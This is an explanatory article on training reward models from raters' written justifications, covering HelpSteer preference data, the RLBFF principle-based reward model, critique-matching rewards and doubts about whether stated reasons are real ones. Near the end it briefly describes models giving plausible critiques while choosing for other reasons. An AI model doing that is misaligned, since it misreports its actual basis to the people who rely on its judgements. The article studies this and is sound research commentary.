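Written reasons can mention things that a fixed list leaves out. NVIDIA asked HelpSteer2-Preference's raters to explain their choices in their own words, to make the data easier to interpret, and they wrote an average of about four sentences per choice. Wang and colleagues then trained language models to compare two responses and varied how much of the explanation the models had to write:

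| What the model learned to write | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Only which response is better | 90.0% |
| A sentence stating the preference | 88.4% |
| The preference and the full justification | 88.1% |

Training models to write the reasons lowered accuracy by about two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn what makes a response better more effectively from people's choices alone than from their explanations. They caution that the dataset had only about 6,600 pairs and that raters wrote their reasons in no fixed format. They still consider the models that write reasons the most interpretable of those they tested, and recommend them for helping people who make the final judgement themselves.

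HelpSteer3-Preference is larger, with 40,476 samples covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and each justified a choice in one or two sentences. The paper presents only preferences as its public dataset, but NVIDIA still instructed raters to score each response on the same five attributes, now from 1 to 5, and to mark any of twelve specific faults.

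The choices aren't independent of the ratings, because the guidelines base the strength of a preference on the difference in helpfulness. Annotators can call one response "much better" only if its helpfulness rating is at least two points higher. Among the other attributes, correctness comes before coherence, and verbosity and complexity should usually have no direct effect unless the responses are otherwise tied.

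The reasons that raters wrote largely follow this ranking. In a keyword count, correctness and coherence each come up in about half of the justifications, verbosity in 31.2%, and complexity in 9.2%. However, these counts are unreliable. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the original paper found correctness keywords in 12.9% of justifications, while the HelpSteer3-Preference paper found the same keywords in 67.7%. The earlier paper counted one justification per pair, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

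### Turning feedback into yes-or-no principles

Written feedback can also supply the criteria for a reward model. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, used 40,821 samples from another part of HelpSteer3, in which up to three people had written a paragraph about each response. From each paragraph, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, listed the principles that the rater had applied, such as "includes inline comments". It also quoted the words supporting each principle and marked whether the response satisfied it.

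The team dropped principles whose quotations did not match the feedback and those that a response only partly satisfied. It then kept a principle only if every other rater of that response had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or about 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results against the original feedback, and their majority verdict agreed with DeepSeek-V3 in 88.9% of cases.

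Requiring raters to agree makes the data more reliable but less likely to reveal unlisted factors. If only one of three raters notices that a response is condescending, the filter removes that principle. The most common words in the principles that passed the filter were clarity, accuracy and relevance, which HelpSteer's attributes already cover.

The reward model reads a prompt, a response and one principle $c$, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its score is

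$$r(x,y,c)=\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No}),$$

which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and about 2.2 when the probability of "Yes" is 90%. A developer can therefore ask for a clarity score and an accuracy score separately. The method doesn't determine how much each should count, so someone still has to choose the principles for each prompt.

This table compares models built on the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The Bradley-Terry results come from both HelpSteer3-Preference and RLBFF:

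| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all preference data | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, general, science and code data | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, multilingual data only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| One fixed principle (helpfulness) | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Flexible principles | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Flexible principles beat the Bradley-Terry model trained on all the data by 5.1 and 7.4 points on the two benchmarks. They beat the best Bradley-Terry result on each benchmark by only 1.2 and 2.6 points, but those two best results came from different models.

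The choice of principles may also have raised the model's scores. Wang and colleagues tested it with a different principle for each type of task, supposedly the one that best described the task. But for JudgeBench's logical reasoning tasks, they used "ethical compliance", a poor description of them. If they chose principles partly by their benchmark scores, the results overstate how well the method would work on new tasks. With accuracy as its only principle, the same model scored 70.9% on JudgeBench.

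To check whether reward models follow principles, the team built PrincipleBench from the fault boxes that HelpSteer3's raters had ticked. It contains 487 pairs in which all three raters agreed that one response satisfied a principle and the other didn't. The flexible model chose correctly in 91.6% of pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which isn't given the principle, chose correctly in 89.5% and did slightly better on factual accuracy (91.5% against 89.4%). Judging general quality is evidently enough to get most of these pairs right. A more demanding test would use pairs in which the response that satisfies the principle is worse overall.

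The team also trained a version that reasons in writing before it answers. It reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, but it is more than 100 times slower and scored only 83.8% on PrincipleBench. When the team used it to train a policy, the policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley-Terry model instead raised the score to 47.5. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the principles from that of the written reasoning.

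### Rewarding a model for giving the right reasons

Other reward models write their own criteria for each prompt and grade the responses against them. They learn from preference data and need no fixed list of attributes or written feedback, but a model can write plausible criteria and choose a response for other reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better response but gave a flawed critique 26.1% of the time. A version of RM-R1, a model trained to write criteria before judging, did so 44.2% of the time.

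Here, "flawed" means the critique had too little in common with a human critique from HelpSteer3. A critique that gave a good reason the human didn't mention would also count as flawed, so these percentages may be too high.

The paper's remedy is to reward a model for giving similar reasons to people. Let $P$ be the share of the model's main points that the human also made, and $Q$ the share of the human's main points that the model made. Their combined similarity is

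$$F=\frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

A correct choice earns 1, plus a bonus if $F$ is above 0.5, and a wrong choice earns 0. For example, if the model makes three points, the human makes two, and they share one, then $P=1/3$, $Q=1/2$ and $F=0.4$, so the model gets no bonus even if it chose correctly.

Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without a critique. This let them train on 164,000 pairs, but each training step took 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model's reported average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 64.8%, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. But the seven listed scores average 63.4%, so the gain was about 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

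### Are written reasons the real reasons?

All these methods assume that people know why they prefer a response. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

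Response order may also have influenced raters in HelpSteer2-Preference, who preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger language models may have written the second response more often, but raters may also have favored what they read last. A rater influenced by order would still have explained the choice in terms of correctness or clarity.

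Instructions to raters also affect the justifications they write. A language model used to classify the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference labeled only 5.9% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humor. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But raters who knew that correctness should come before style might have liked a response for its friendliness and justified their preference by citing its content. HelpSteer3's guidelines go further, telling raters to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that", which makes it harder to report a personal reaction.

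Length is a clearer example. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, verbosity should rarely affect a choice, yet the reward model trained on the general, science and code data was very sensitive to it. When both responses were short, the model ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect response was long, this fell to 59.8%. For the model trained on the multilingual data, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%. Raters may have preferred longer responses because they were more complete, so this doesn't prove that they broke the guidelines. But a developer who read only the guidelines and the written reasons would not have expected the first model to depend so much on length.

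Even when a model's critique matches a human's, the human's stated reason may not have caused their choice, and the model may have learned to write that reason while basing its own choice on something else.

Written reasons are still a good source of hypotheses. If many raters mention clarity, a researcher can test whether it affects preferences by rewriting responses to be more or less clear and asking new people to choose between the versions.
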